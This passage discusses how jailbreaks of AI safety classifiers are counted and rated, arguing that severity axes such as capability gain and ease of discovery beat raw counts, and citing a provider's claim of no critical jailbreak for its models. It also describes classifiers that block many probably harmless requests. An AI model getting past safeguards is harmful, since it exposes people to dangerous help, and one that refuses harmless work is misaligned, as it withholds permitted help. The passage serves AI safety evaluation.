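### Jailbreaks that reach only the safety margin

A simple count of jailbreaks is misleading when a classifier has a wide safety margin, meaning that it also blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Suppose two providers protect equally well against dangerous requests, but only the first has such a margin. Testers find ten ways past the first provider's classifier, nine of which unlock only harmless help, and one way past the second's. The first provider appears ten times worse, even though the second gives the same harmless help without a jailbreak.

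Severity scores would remove the nine harmless cases from the comparison. They would also have given the US government and Anthropic a common way to discuss the Amazon report that led to June's export controls. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in the report, the capability gain was zero and the rating would have been CJS-0.

The result depends heavily on who does the scoring. Scoring capability gain requires judging what other tools can do, and a provider has an interest in finding that they can do a lot. Adding the axes can also give an easily obtained jailbreak with a small capability gain the same total as a secret one with a large gain, though governments might want to treat them very differently.

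Anthropic used the four axes in September, when it announced that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. It defines a critical jailbreak as one that is easy to find, easy to use and universal, and that works on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that only a few specialists could find might not count as critical but still be dangerous if they used it.
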